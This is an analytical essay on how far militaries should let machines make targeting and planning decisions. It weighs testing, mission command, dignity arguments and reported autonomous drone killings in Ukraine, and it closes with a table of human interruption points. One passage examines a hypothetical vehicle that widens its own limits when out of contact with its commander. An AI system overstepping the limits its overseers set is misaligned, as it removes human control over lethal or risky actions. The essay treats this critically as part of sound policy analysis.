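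So the level of a decision matters, but so do whether errors occur together and whether anyone detects them. Detection is easy to overrate. If analysts assess the damage with the same software that identified the target, they will count a burning drilling rig as a destroyed launcher. Detection also takes time. At the 1,000 targets a day reported from the war against Iran, 50 attacks take 72 minutes. If a proper assessment takes six hours, 250 attacks will have gone ahead before anyone sees the result of the first.

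Correlated errors also occur at the lowest level, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Scharre contrasts this with people, who differ enough that thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. In a 2025 US Air Force planning experiment, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A single flaw therefore caused at least two thirds of the bad recommendations.

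A human commander can also choose the wrong category, but some of the crews carrying out the order are likely to notice that they are aiming at drilling rigs and say so. A fleet of identical machines offers no such protection, which is a reason to keep people at more than one level.

A harder objection to the first premise is that great harm can build up without any broad decision. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli points out that an autonomous operation breaks down into actions that each look permissible, such as moving to a position or scanning an area. The harm comes from the sequence, so checking the actions one at a time cannot reveal it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes human agency in targeting as spread over many places and linked systems, so perhaps nobody made the decision as a whole. Johnson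 (2022) expects that, for similar reasons, the strategic effects of AI-supported tactical decisions will be hard to contain. An armed drone on patrol during a crisis may have permission only to attack radars, but if it attacks one before the shooting starts, it has in effect opened hostilities.

Commanders can partly answer this objection by limiting totals as well as single acts. The stop after 50 attacks is one such limit, and others could cover an area, a period or a stock of ammunition. When the machine reaches a limit, a person decides whether the total may increase. The objection keeps some force, because a hundred permitted drone movements may close off a port without exceeding any numerical limit. Somebody therefore also has to look at the pattern the movements form.

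### Which tasks can be tested

To test a system, engineers need a range of situations it will meet and an agreed right answer for each. A fuse has so few inputs that they can try most of them, but larger programs soon have too many. Scharre cites studies that put the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Conditions outside the software add more combinations to test. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, which nobody had thought to test.

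Some civilian guidance turns the premise into a rule for when an AI system may gain autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, grades each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result and how serious an error would be. A system moves to a higher level of autonomy only on evidence from the same type of task at lower levels, however capable it is in general. If errors would be serious, it stays at the second of the four levels, even with a mature record on a well-defined task whose results are easy to check.

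But a narrow task can still be very hard to test. "Is this a tank?" is about as narrow as a targeting question gets, with only two possible answers, but the images a model might have to classify vary endlessly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Germany or Russia because the landscape differs. Such a model can be confident even when it is wrong. What engineers can test depends on how much the inputs vary, as well as on the consequences of the answer.

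Broad tasks are proving easier to test than the premise allows. In the Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, software and human staff drew up plans for combined operations, and the organisers scored the results. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment the best software took under a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of theirs were viable. The scenario may partly explain the low human score, since Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026)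 reports that Air Force training does not typically cover it.

These results refute the premise as it stands, but leave room for a more modest version. The organisers could score the plans because they knew what a workable plan looked like in terms of fuel, timing, routes and risk. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people had to add its effects by hand. A test range can stage thousands of missile intercepts, but nobody can run the same war twice to see whether bombing the power stations shortened it. Defense One (2015) made a similar distinction, observing that autonomous systems work best in predictable settings where one action is objectively right, such as landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. An article in Military Strategy Magazine draws on experiments at the US Army War College to question whether language models are currently suited to operational and strategic planning.

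### Values and the corporal

Clever machines threaten the third premise least. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which settles what the possible outcomes are worth. Machines have made prediction much easier. Economists expect cheaper bread to raise the demand for butter, because people use them together. By the same logic, easier prediction makes judgement more valuable, since someone has to decide what each new prediction is good for.

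They sort military work by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgement is well defined. Machines have the advantage in logistics and administration, which meet both conditions, while people do better in strategy and command, which meet neither. Where data are plentiful but the judgement is difficult, as in intelligence and planning, they expect people and machines to work together. A clear goal can make a task look suitable for a machine even when the data are poor. An order to destroy every launcher is well defined, but a machine with poor images may attack the wrong vehicles.

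Goldfarb and Lindsay's own discussion also contains the best objection to using level as a guide. In the 1990s the US Marine general Charles Krulak wrote of the "strategic corporal", whose small tactical actions could have large political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase the demands on junior personnel like this, who will have to weigh local politics while judging whether a system's data are reliable. The private at the checkpoint already has to make that kind of judgement about a single car.

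The premise that broad decisions involve values allows for some narrow ones involving them too, so the checkpoint case does not refute it. The case does show that a low level is not enough to qualify a decision for a machine. The decision must be both narrow and easy to judge, and the checkpoint decision is hard to judge.

### Control through design

Perhaps people can exercise that judgement in advance. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in another article for the Modern War Institute that real control over military AI lies in its design, and that a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest. An operator under fire is stressed and tired, and has little time and no more information than the system.

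Santoro gives the example of intelligence that links a threat to a white van, when most white vans are harmless. As with the confidence setting for recognising launchers, a rule that misses fewer bombs will kill more innocent people. Suppose ten vans in 1,000 carry bombs. At one setting, the software might flag nine of them along with 50 harmless vans. At a stricter setting, it might flag six along with ten harmless vans, which would let three more bombs through but spare the people in 40 more harmless vans. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should make this choice beforehand, in line with doctrine and the law, and the system should then apply it consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual attacks.

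This argument is convincing about who should set the balance, because a country's policy on civilian deaths should not vary from one frightened young soldier to the next. It is less convincing as a substitute for judgement on the spot, because the designers' choice depends on facts that change. If families start to flee the city in white vans and only one van in 1,000 now carries a bomb, the first setting flags about 50 harmless vans for every bomb it finds. The software would then be applying a policy that nobody chose, even though its settings had not changed.

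A soldier at the roadside might notice the mattresses on the roofs. Santoro replies that any cue systematic enough to guide a person can in principle go into the model, and that if a situation is too novel for the software, a tired human is unlikely to do better. This argument is fair when the person sees only the system's display and has three seconds to decide, but weaker when the person can wait or can see things the sensors miss.

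Another difficulty is that leaders often discover their goals, and how hard they are willing to fight for them, only as events unfold, as Payne (2015) notes in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*. They therefore can't write these preferences into a program in advance.

A mistake in the design settings also affects every case, as with the machine that picked the wrong category of target, so the proposal depends heavily on operators noticing that something is wrong. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly warns that final approval of a strike comes too late, since algorithms may have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Both articles conclude that people have to intervene earlier. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* goes further and calls for human command to remain active at every level, because present systems can't accurately interpret intent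 or assess the moral weight of consequences.

If control lies in design, it matters who the designer is. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a state may keep a person in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines which options the person sees and what the model will refuse to do. A software update could then change how a brigade chooses its targets without any officer's agreement. To keep the supplier from making such decisions, the paper proposes that the state retain control of the choice of model version, the thresholds, the logs and the final approval, among other things.

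### Taking authority back

The fourth premise is partly about how weapons programmes become entrenched. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how programmes gain supporters once they are funded, units come to depend on their equipment, and doctrine adapts to it. The group concludes that Congress should set limits before systems enter service, because imposing them later will be much harder.

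However, armed forces withdraw authority all the time. A crew can switch the ship's guns back to manual in a moment, and a general can change a procedure overnight. The premise that authority is hard to take back may also count against the narrow decisions the argument approves of. For example, a navy that has relied on automatic guns for decades would find it hard to give them up.

People can take some jobs back from a machine more easily than others. A sailor can take back the guns with a switch and some practice, but a headquarters can take back campaign planning only if its staff have kept planning campaigns. Henley recounts that officers who began the third DASH experiment as sceptics came to trust the software during the exercise, and that one of them called it a solid starting point to build from. If a machine produces better plans in a twentieth of the time, few commands will pay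 for people to keep drafting plans by hand. The general would still have the right to stop using the machine, but might have no staff left who could plan without it. A determined ministry could resist this tendency by making its staff practise.

### Lost links, fast enemies and tired soldiers

The strongest opposition to the conclusion comes from people who have to fight. Enemies jam radio links, and a drone that has lost its link can act only on the authority it already has. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate loop, but also the point at which the risk of an unintended attack is highest, because no one can step in. The need for speed also favors delegation. Payne writes that pausing for guidance from above is a poor strategy when the enemy's machines can respond quickly by themselves. *Responsibility in Machine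 Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, reports a growing fear that hesitation is a strategic liability, and says this fear may lead armed forces to field systems before understanding the systems' limits.

The conclusion already makes some room for this, since it lets machines settle whatever the task requires. A drone that loses contact on its way to a particular bridge needs authority to finish the attack or abandon it. It doesn't need authority to look for a different bridge. Similarly, missiles that arrive in seconds are a reason to automate the interception, but they do not make it any more urgent to decide which industries to bomb next month. (Crises in which machines on both sides react to one another are harder, and raise the question of when to refer a decision upward.)

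The word "requires" is the weak point, because a commander who wants a machine to have more freedom can define its task more broadly. "Suppress the air defences of this province" requires far more authority than "destroy this radar". The limit means little unless someone other than the system's user has a say in defining the task.

Another objection is that machine decisions are more dangerous at low levels, because lethal decisions there leave people the least time to correct a machine. A general, by contrast, can take a day to review a campaign plan that a machine has drafted. On this reasoning, machines should be used for high-level planning, where people have time to check their output, and people should decide when to fire.

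Proposing a decision is different from making it. An article in War on the Rocks points out that decisions at every level involve several steps, which need not all be handed to a machine. A general who properly examines a machine's plan and then adopts it has made the decision. The argument for keeping machine decisions at the lowest level restricts only what machines may decide, so they may still draft plans.

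The review may not be leisurely in practice. In the second DASH experiment, the software made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and Breaking Defense notes that these take more expertise to catch. The Air Force Test Center reports that two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, reading one supplier's output would take more than 100 hours. Commanders will read only the few solutions that the software ranks highest, so the ranking will exclude most of the options before a commander sees them.

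Finally, machines may do better than soldiers. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) links drone operators' fatigue, distress and mental overload to slower reactions and mistakes. Machines don't suffer from these conditions. A lower error rate means fewer people killed by mistake, which is a serious reason to use machines, though whether a machine may kill at all is a separate moral question.

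But an average can hide the failures that matter most. Defense One raises the question of how to judge driverless cars that cut road deaths by 90 per cent if a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. In the military example above, soldiers make 40 independent mistakes in 1,000 attacks and a machine makes 20. If the machine also has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong category of target in every attack, it still averages only about 30 mistakes, but it carries a small risk of a catastrophe that the soldiers would be unlikely to cause. A commander who can stop the machine after 50 attacks should probably use it, but one who cannot has reason to hesitate. Fatigue and fear mostly affect the people doing the fighting, so the objection based on them mainly supports machine decisions at the low level where the argument already allows them.

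### Two meanings of "lowest"

"Lowest" can mean narrowest in scope or closest to the fighting, and a decision is often one without being the other. A program that assigns radio frequencies at a headquarters makes narrow decisions far from the fighting. A captain surrounded in a town who must decide whether to surrender the garrison is in the middle of the fighting, but the decision is broad because it affects everyone there.

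So far, "lowest level" has meant the narrowest scope. In mission command it means the level closest to the fighting, because the person on the spot sees more. Generals who direct platoons from a screen are a familiar worry, and *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that networks may also draw too much authority up to political leaders. Payne is a little sceptical of such worries, because senior commanders have limited attention, and thinks AI threatens mission command from below. A machine at the front acts too fast for anyone to supervise, and the commander's stated intent may not cover everything it could do.

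Confusing the two meanings can make mission command look like an argument for autonomous weapons. Front-line officers get wide discretion because they can understand the purpose of an order, notice when the order no longer serves it, and answer for the result. A weapon in the same trench has the same view and perhaps better sensors, but being close to the fighting doesn't give it any of those abilities.

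### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless argues for extending mission command to machines. It contends that meaningful human control, the standard many states and campaigners favour, assumes close supervision, which slows the machine down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Under mission command, a commander would state the purpose of the mission, the result wanted and the risks to accept, and the machine would choose the method within those bounds. The paper describes this as "driving execution to the lowest possible level", which here means the level closest to the fighting.

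A fictional story illustrates the argument. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander instead uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes: one fast but exposed, one slow but hidden, and one in between. The commander picks the middle route. He or she tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey.

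On the way, dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. The vehicle makes that decision itself and reports it. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour at once. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

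Much of this is attractive because the commander's limits are explicit, the vehicle detects when it has reached one, and responsibility stays with a person whom the army already holds accountable. Hepworth and colleagues admit that one main principle of mission command does not apply to machines, since a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander in return. They rate the other main principles, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, as applicable, which makes them more optimistic than a 2020 assessment. Their rating relies heavily on a vehicle that does not exist, so it is a hypothesis about what engineers could build.

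The proposal is also in tension with the second premise. Its designers say that a robot limited to a few actions in tightly constrained settings would be of little use to a commander. They therefore want machines that can interpret a goal, plan for it and manage the risks, which are the hardest kind to test. They accept that nobody may be able to predict what such a machine will do in every circumstance, and aim instead to shape its choices through constraints and preferences. They would also let it break its mission into parts and delegate those to other machines, which could easily produce large results that nobody decided on.

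Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the kind a good human subordinate would show. The machine also relaxed its own limits because it could not reach the person who set them. Human commanders may narrow the permissions they receive but not widen them, so an army that lets machines widen theirs gives them a freedom it denies its commanders. Hardly anyone would object to this in a vehicle with a patient on board and a few extra minutes at stake, but few would accept it in an armed vehicle that extended the area in which it could fire.

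The commander could avoid the problem by stating in the order what the vehicle should do if nobody answers. Oktenli would make inaction the default, so that a system stops before any high-stakes action unless it has authorisation. That suits a weapon, since a target that escapes can usually be attacked later, but it would have left the wounded soldier waiting behind a fallen tree.

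## Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

So far, the arguments for and against letting a machine decide have rested on results, such as how far a mistake spreads and whether engineers can test the task. Many critics of autonomous weapons think a human must always make the decision to kill a person, regardless of results. They hold this view even when the decision is only whether to shoot one soldier in one trench, and even if the machine would make fewer mistakes than the troops it replaces.

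### What attackers owe their victims

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, told governments as the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), this objection would remain even if machines learned to obey the law reliably, though some other worries would fade. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his statement that machines "lack morality and mortality". When a machine selects a target and fires by itself, no soldier who knows what it means to die can stop to ask whether the killing is right. Heyns also thought that gunpowder and nuclear bombs had only changed the weapons, while these robots would change who uses them. He asked states for a moratorium to give them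 time to think.

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave the argument a tighter form. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, based it on the rights to life and due process. In outline:

1. Everyone has a right to life, and others may override it only under limited conditions.
2. Before anyone overrides it, a person must make a considered and informed judgement that those conditions hold in the particular case.
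3. An automated process cannot make that judgement.
4. So nobody may delegate to such a process the authority to start using lethal force.

Accuracy alone would not satisfy Asaro, as the example of a trial shows. Even if a program predicted verdicts perfectly, a court that jailed people on its predictions would deny them a hearing, and defendants have a right to one as well as to the correct verdict. Asaro applies the same principle to policing, border control and prisons, where the comparison with a court is close. War is much less like a trial, because soldiers may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy without anyone first asking whether that particular man deserves to die.

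The second premise therefore requires more than most victims of war have received. Asaro answers that the law of war already implies human judgement, because someone has to distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm. That may be right, but the law requires a judgement about each attack, and one attack can kill dozens of people whom nobody has considered individually.

### Shells and mines

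The most common objection is that a shell or a mine shows its victim no more respect than a drone does. Gunners who fire at a map reference never see the people they kill, while a weapon with a camera can at least observe its target before striking. Andrew Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts would go further and require future weapons to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit.

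Critics can reply that gunners who shell a trench have at least decided that whoever is there at that minute may die, while the user of a hunting drone lets its computers choose both the person and the minute, as Heyns (2017) points out. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. Gunners who shell a crossroads at random intervals all night don't know who will be passing. Anyone who fully accepts the dignity argument should probably condemn that practice too.

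Mines are a better example for the critics, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) cites the ban as a model for new limits on autonomous weapons. States first tried restrictions and precautions, then banned the mines outright when these proved too weak. But they did so mainly because mines can't distinguish soldiers from farmers, so the ban is weak evidence that governments were defending anyone's dignity. The same objection would not apply to a drone that could make that distinction.

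Robert Sparrow, who founded a campaign group with Asaro and others in 2009, offers what seems the most honest version of the argument. He argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest charge of disrespect holds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, then whether it insults the victim depends largely on convention. Such conventions can matter a great deal. Armies punish soldiers for mutilating corpses, for example, even though it does the dead no further injury. Sparrow thinks the convention against killing by machine is strong enough to justify a ban. But the convention could weaken as people get used to such weapons, which would also weaken this version of the argument.

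### Killing for the right reasons

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, delegating life-and-death decisions to machines deprives victims of dignity and diminishes the moral agency of the people who delegate. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed a related idea in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015).

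Purves, Jenkins and Strawser first argue that a machine cannot reproduce moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to a list of rules. This argument is harder to rely on now than it looked in 2015, because many current systems learn from examples instead of following a written list. Their second argument does not depend on the first. They suppose that a machine's choices are at least as good as those of the best soldier, and compare it with a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because the war lets him kill people of a group he hates. He is careful to shoot only lawful targets. Something still seems wrong with his killings, and since he picks the right targets, the fault must lie in his reasons. A machine has no hatred, but on their view it cannot act for good reasons either, so its killings would be morally deficient in at least one respect, however well it chose.

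The obvious reply is that having no reasons differs from having vile ones. Nobody objects to bullets for having no reasons, because the reasons that count are those of the person who fired. If Bellaby is right that today's machines are not agents, then an autonomous weapon is more like the bullet than the racist, and we should look at the commander's reasons. But a commander can have a good reason to kill a particular person only by knowing something about who that person is and what they are doing. Both moral arguments therefore lead back to the test for machine decisions, which depends on what the last human to examine the evidence had settled.

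Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that such weapons are "deficient in at least one respect". In the earlier example, soldiers make 40 fatal mistakes and a machine makes 20. Using soldiers so that the killing has better motives would mean 20 more deaths, and the families of those 20 people would find that justification strange. The argument gives armies a reason to avoid such weapons, but saving enough lives would outweigh it.

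### Arkin's case for obedient machines

The central question for Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is whether machines could save lives on that scale. Heyns's report cites Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, for the view that autonomous weapons could make war more humane, so rejecting them outright might fail to protect life.

Arkin starts from how badly soldiers behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. People kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or revenge, or because they see what they expect to see. A machine has none of these emotions. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait to be shot at before it fires. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended attack against coded rules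 from the law of war and blocks any that would break them.

Much of this was speculation in 2009, and no armed force has published evidence that a weapon can apply those rules in a crowded street. People who oppose machine killing in principle shouldn't rely on this lack of evidence, though, because the machines keep improving.

A better answer is that a machine that feels no anger also feels no mercy. The ICRC argues that only humans can show mercy and compassion. The law of war permits many killings that decent people avoid. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy who is washing in a stream, but some snipers have chosen not to. A machine that followed the law perfectly would take every lawful shot unless someone had programmed it not to. Its makers could program it to spare bathers, but they could not list in advance every situation in which a person might show mercy.

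Arkin's governor could also stop a human soldier from firing when the software detects a mistake. The critics have no reason to oppose this use, because nothing in the dignity argument requires a killing to go ahead after such a warning. Asaro, too, wants engineers to work on improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers. Armies could require the soldier and the software to agree before anyone fires.

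Suppose that troops meet 1,000 harmless people and 100 attackers. Acting alone, the soldiers would fire on 40 of the harmless people and the machine would fire on 20, and each would recognise 90 of the attackers. If both had to agree before firing and their mistakes were unrelated, they would fire on about one harmless person. They would also fire on only 81 of the attackers, and the other 19 might kill some of the troops. In practice some mistakes would overlap, since smoke may obscure the view of both a soldier and a camera. Still, if requiring agreement brings even half the calculated benefit, Arkin's evidence about soldiers is a reason to give them a machine that can block their fire, but not yet a reason to let the machine decide whom to kill.

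### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the kind of error such a brake might catch. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours in, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two other Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

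Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close combat on the ground. But the incident does not clearly support that conclusion, because human judgement failed in almost ideal conditions. The Rangers were elite troops with radios and aircraft overhead, and all their information was consistent. A machine with the same intercepts and reports would very likely have fired too.

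The inputs may have agreed because people who have just heard that the enemy is close are likely to see an enemy in any movement. The second and third reports therefore perhaps added less evidence than they seemed to. Ramos accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would again serve as a check on human judgment.

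Human judgement helped that day only after the shots, when someone made a panicked radio call and an officer understood what had happened and took responsibility for it. Whether anyone could answer for a machine's mistake in the same way is a separate question, about responsibility. Those responses were valuable, but they did not make the shooting more accurate, so Ramos's claim that AI "structurally" can't replace people in ground combat needs other support. The support the article offers is that intentions are hard to read. A child crouched by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

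### A surrender, a child and an empty vehicle

Three cases show the limits of each side's argument. In the first, a soldier drops his rifle and raises both hands. The law forbids attacking a person who is surrendering. Arkin has a point here, because a machine can wait to see what the soldier does, while a frightened nineteen-year-old may fire. But surrender often takes more than a gesture. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to piloted drones by signalling to the camera until the pilot understood and led them across the lines. A drone without a radio link might break off its attack, but it could not tell anyone to take the man prisoner, and the next drone might kill him. For now this case favors a human decision, but mainly for practical reasons, most of which would no longer apply if a machine could recognize a surrender and call for help.

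The case of a child carrying a rifle is harder. Soldiers may lawfully fire on a child who is fighting, but not on one who is taking a hunting rifle home. A machine could accurately identify the rifle and the child's age and still fail to distinguish these cases. Its designers could make it hold fire until the child shot at it, which many patrols could not safely do themselves. But if the machine was protecting a patrol, the delay might get a soldier killed. The designers could instead prevent it from ever firing at children, but the enemy might respond by arming more of them. The need for context and the weight of values are enough to make this a human-level decision, even without the argument from dignity. The right-reasons argument adds a point many people will recognise, that if someone has to kill this child, it should be a person who understands how terrible that is.

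Destroying an uncrewed vehicle with nobody aboard puts no one's life or dignity at stake, so neither moral argument applies, and Arkin and Asaro need not disagree about it. The only problem is making sure that the vehicle is empty. A vehicle without a crew can still have a passenger, like the wounded soldier in the story told by Hepworth and colleagues, and CSIS lists casualty evacuation among the jobs that uncrewed systems now do in Ukraine. A machine that attacks "uncrewed ground vehicles" as a class would sooner or later hit one carrying a wounded person.

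### People and objects as targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its proposal on this contrast between people and things. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. It would also prohibit those that target people, partly on ethical grounds and partly to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* lists several limits that states could impose, such as confining the weapons to objects that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to a set area, duration and number of attacks, so that a person can still judge the specific attack.

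The proposal has not yet become a treaty. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The proposal is problematic because many military objects have people inside. A tank usually has a crew of three or four. Under the proposal, a drone could decide on its own to attack the tank and kill all of them, but not to attack one of them walking beside it. This makes no sense if the rule exists so that no person dies by a machine's choice. The rule is even harder to defend for motorcycles, which Russian troops often ride into assaults, because attacking the motorcycle is hardly different from attacking the man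 on it.

A better reason for the line is that a person's status as a target can change quickly. A tank remains a military object, but a man on foot may be a fighter one minute and a wounded man whom nobody may attack the next. Sensors also recognise tanks more reliably than intentions. On this reading, the rule keeps machines away from the targets they are most likely to get wrong, and incidentally protects most of what the dignity argument is meant to protect. Allowing machines to attack crewed vehicles would then be a compromise, and supporters of the proposal would do better to admit it.

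The same reasoning applies to buildings. A barracks is military by nature, but an apartment block becomes a lawful target only if fighters use it, and finding that out takes context that sensors miss. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature" would exclude the apartment block. Without such limits, a ban on targeting people would still let a drone attack houses. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing from the British campaign group Article 36, supports the ban but stresses that it isn't enough by itself.

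### Reported killings in Ukraine

Two incidents that became public in 2026 may have involved the first documented deaths in this war from weapons that picked their own targets. The evidence for the two incidents differs considerably.

The earlier one comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who told New Scientist about a single trial near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones flew to the front, cut their communications and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead".

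Nobody watched the drones strike. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the coverage, reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and the testers inferred the cause. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial. The story is plausible, but it depends on the account of one man whose company sells drones. If it is true, it is close to the purest case of what Heyns and Asaro feared, because people chose only the area, the software selected whom to kill there, and a soldier who wanted to surrender would have had nobody to surrender to.

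In the second incident, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team, cited by Kramer in the New York Times, say that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and pick its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall as it approached.

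Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it used to steer and code for recognising targets.

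Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The investigators are also all on one side of the war. Later accounts add little independent support. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) credits the New York Times, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites a September briefing in the Guardian along with the same investigation. The evidence is still much stronger than for the trial near Bakhmut, because it includes physical parts and readable code.

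These reports seem to contradict CSIS's view that nobody has fielded full autonomy. Its paper defines full autonomy strictly, as a machine that takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and method of attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone had its destination from the start, so it seems to fall short of that definition. Trials also don't count as fielding, and Bondar, who co-wrote the paper, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting. But the paper later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition.

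It is also doubtful that the drone in Zaporizhzhia decided to kill anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators selected a category of target, not a victim. They also selected the gas station, in a city full of civilians, and that human choice may be the worst thing about the attack. The software was left to find a tank, and the drone flew into a wall near three people whom neither the software nor the operators had selected. A ban on weapons that target people would not have covered this drone, because it was targeting an object. The Red Cross's other limits would have covered it, because a gas station is not military by nature and civilians were all around it.

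## Where humans can interrupt a machine decision

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so once it was in the air nobody could have called it off. Its operators could have prevented the three deaths only before launch. Many weapons give people later chances as well. An interruption point is a place in a process where a person can question, stop or change what the machine is about to do or is doing. The main kinds, roughly in the order in which they arise, are these:

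| Interruption point | What the person sees | What the person can do | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before launch | Orders, maps and intelligence | Choose the kinds of target, the area and the duration | The machine acts within the limits it already has |
| Consent gate | A proposed target | Approve or refuse | No attack |
| Veto window | A proposed target and a countdown | Stop the attack before time runs out | The attack goes ahead |
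| Pause when a condition changes | An alert that something no longer fits the plan | Tell the machine to continue, change or stop | It keeps waiting or gives up, if the design is cautious |
| Abort during the attack | The weapon's position or camera picture | Call the weapon off | The attack continues |
| Automatic expiry of permission | A clock or a count running out | Renew the permission | The machine stops |

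Limits set before launch are a borderline case, because the person acts before there is anything to interrupt. But they may be the only control left if the link to the weapon fails. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how the United States used such limits. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to the enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that can do 30 knots may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large.

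The Pentagon also developed and tested LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It never fielded the weapon, because its leaders thought a wider search or a longer flight made an unintended attack too likely. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

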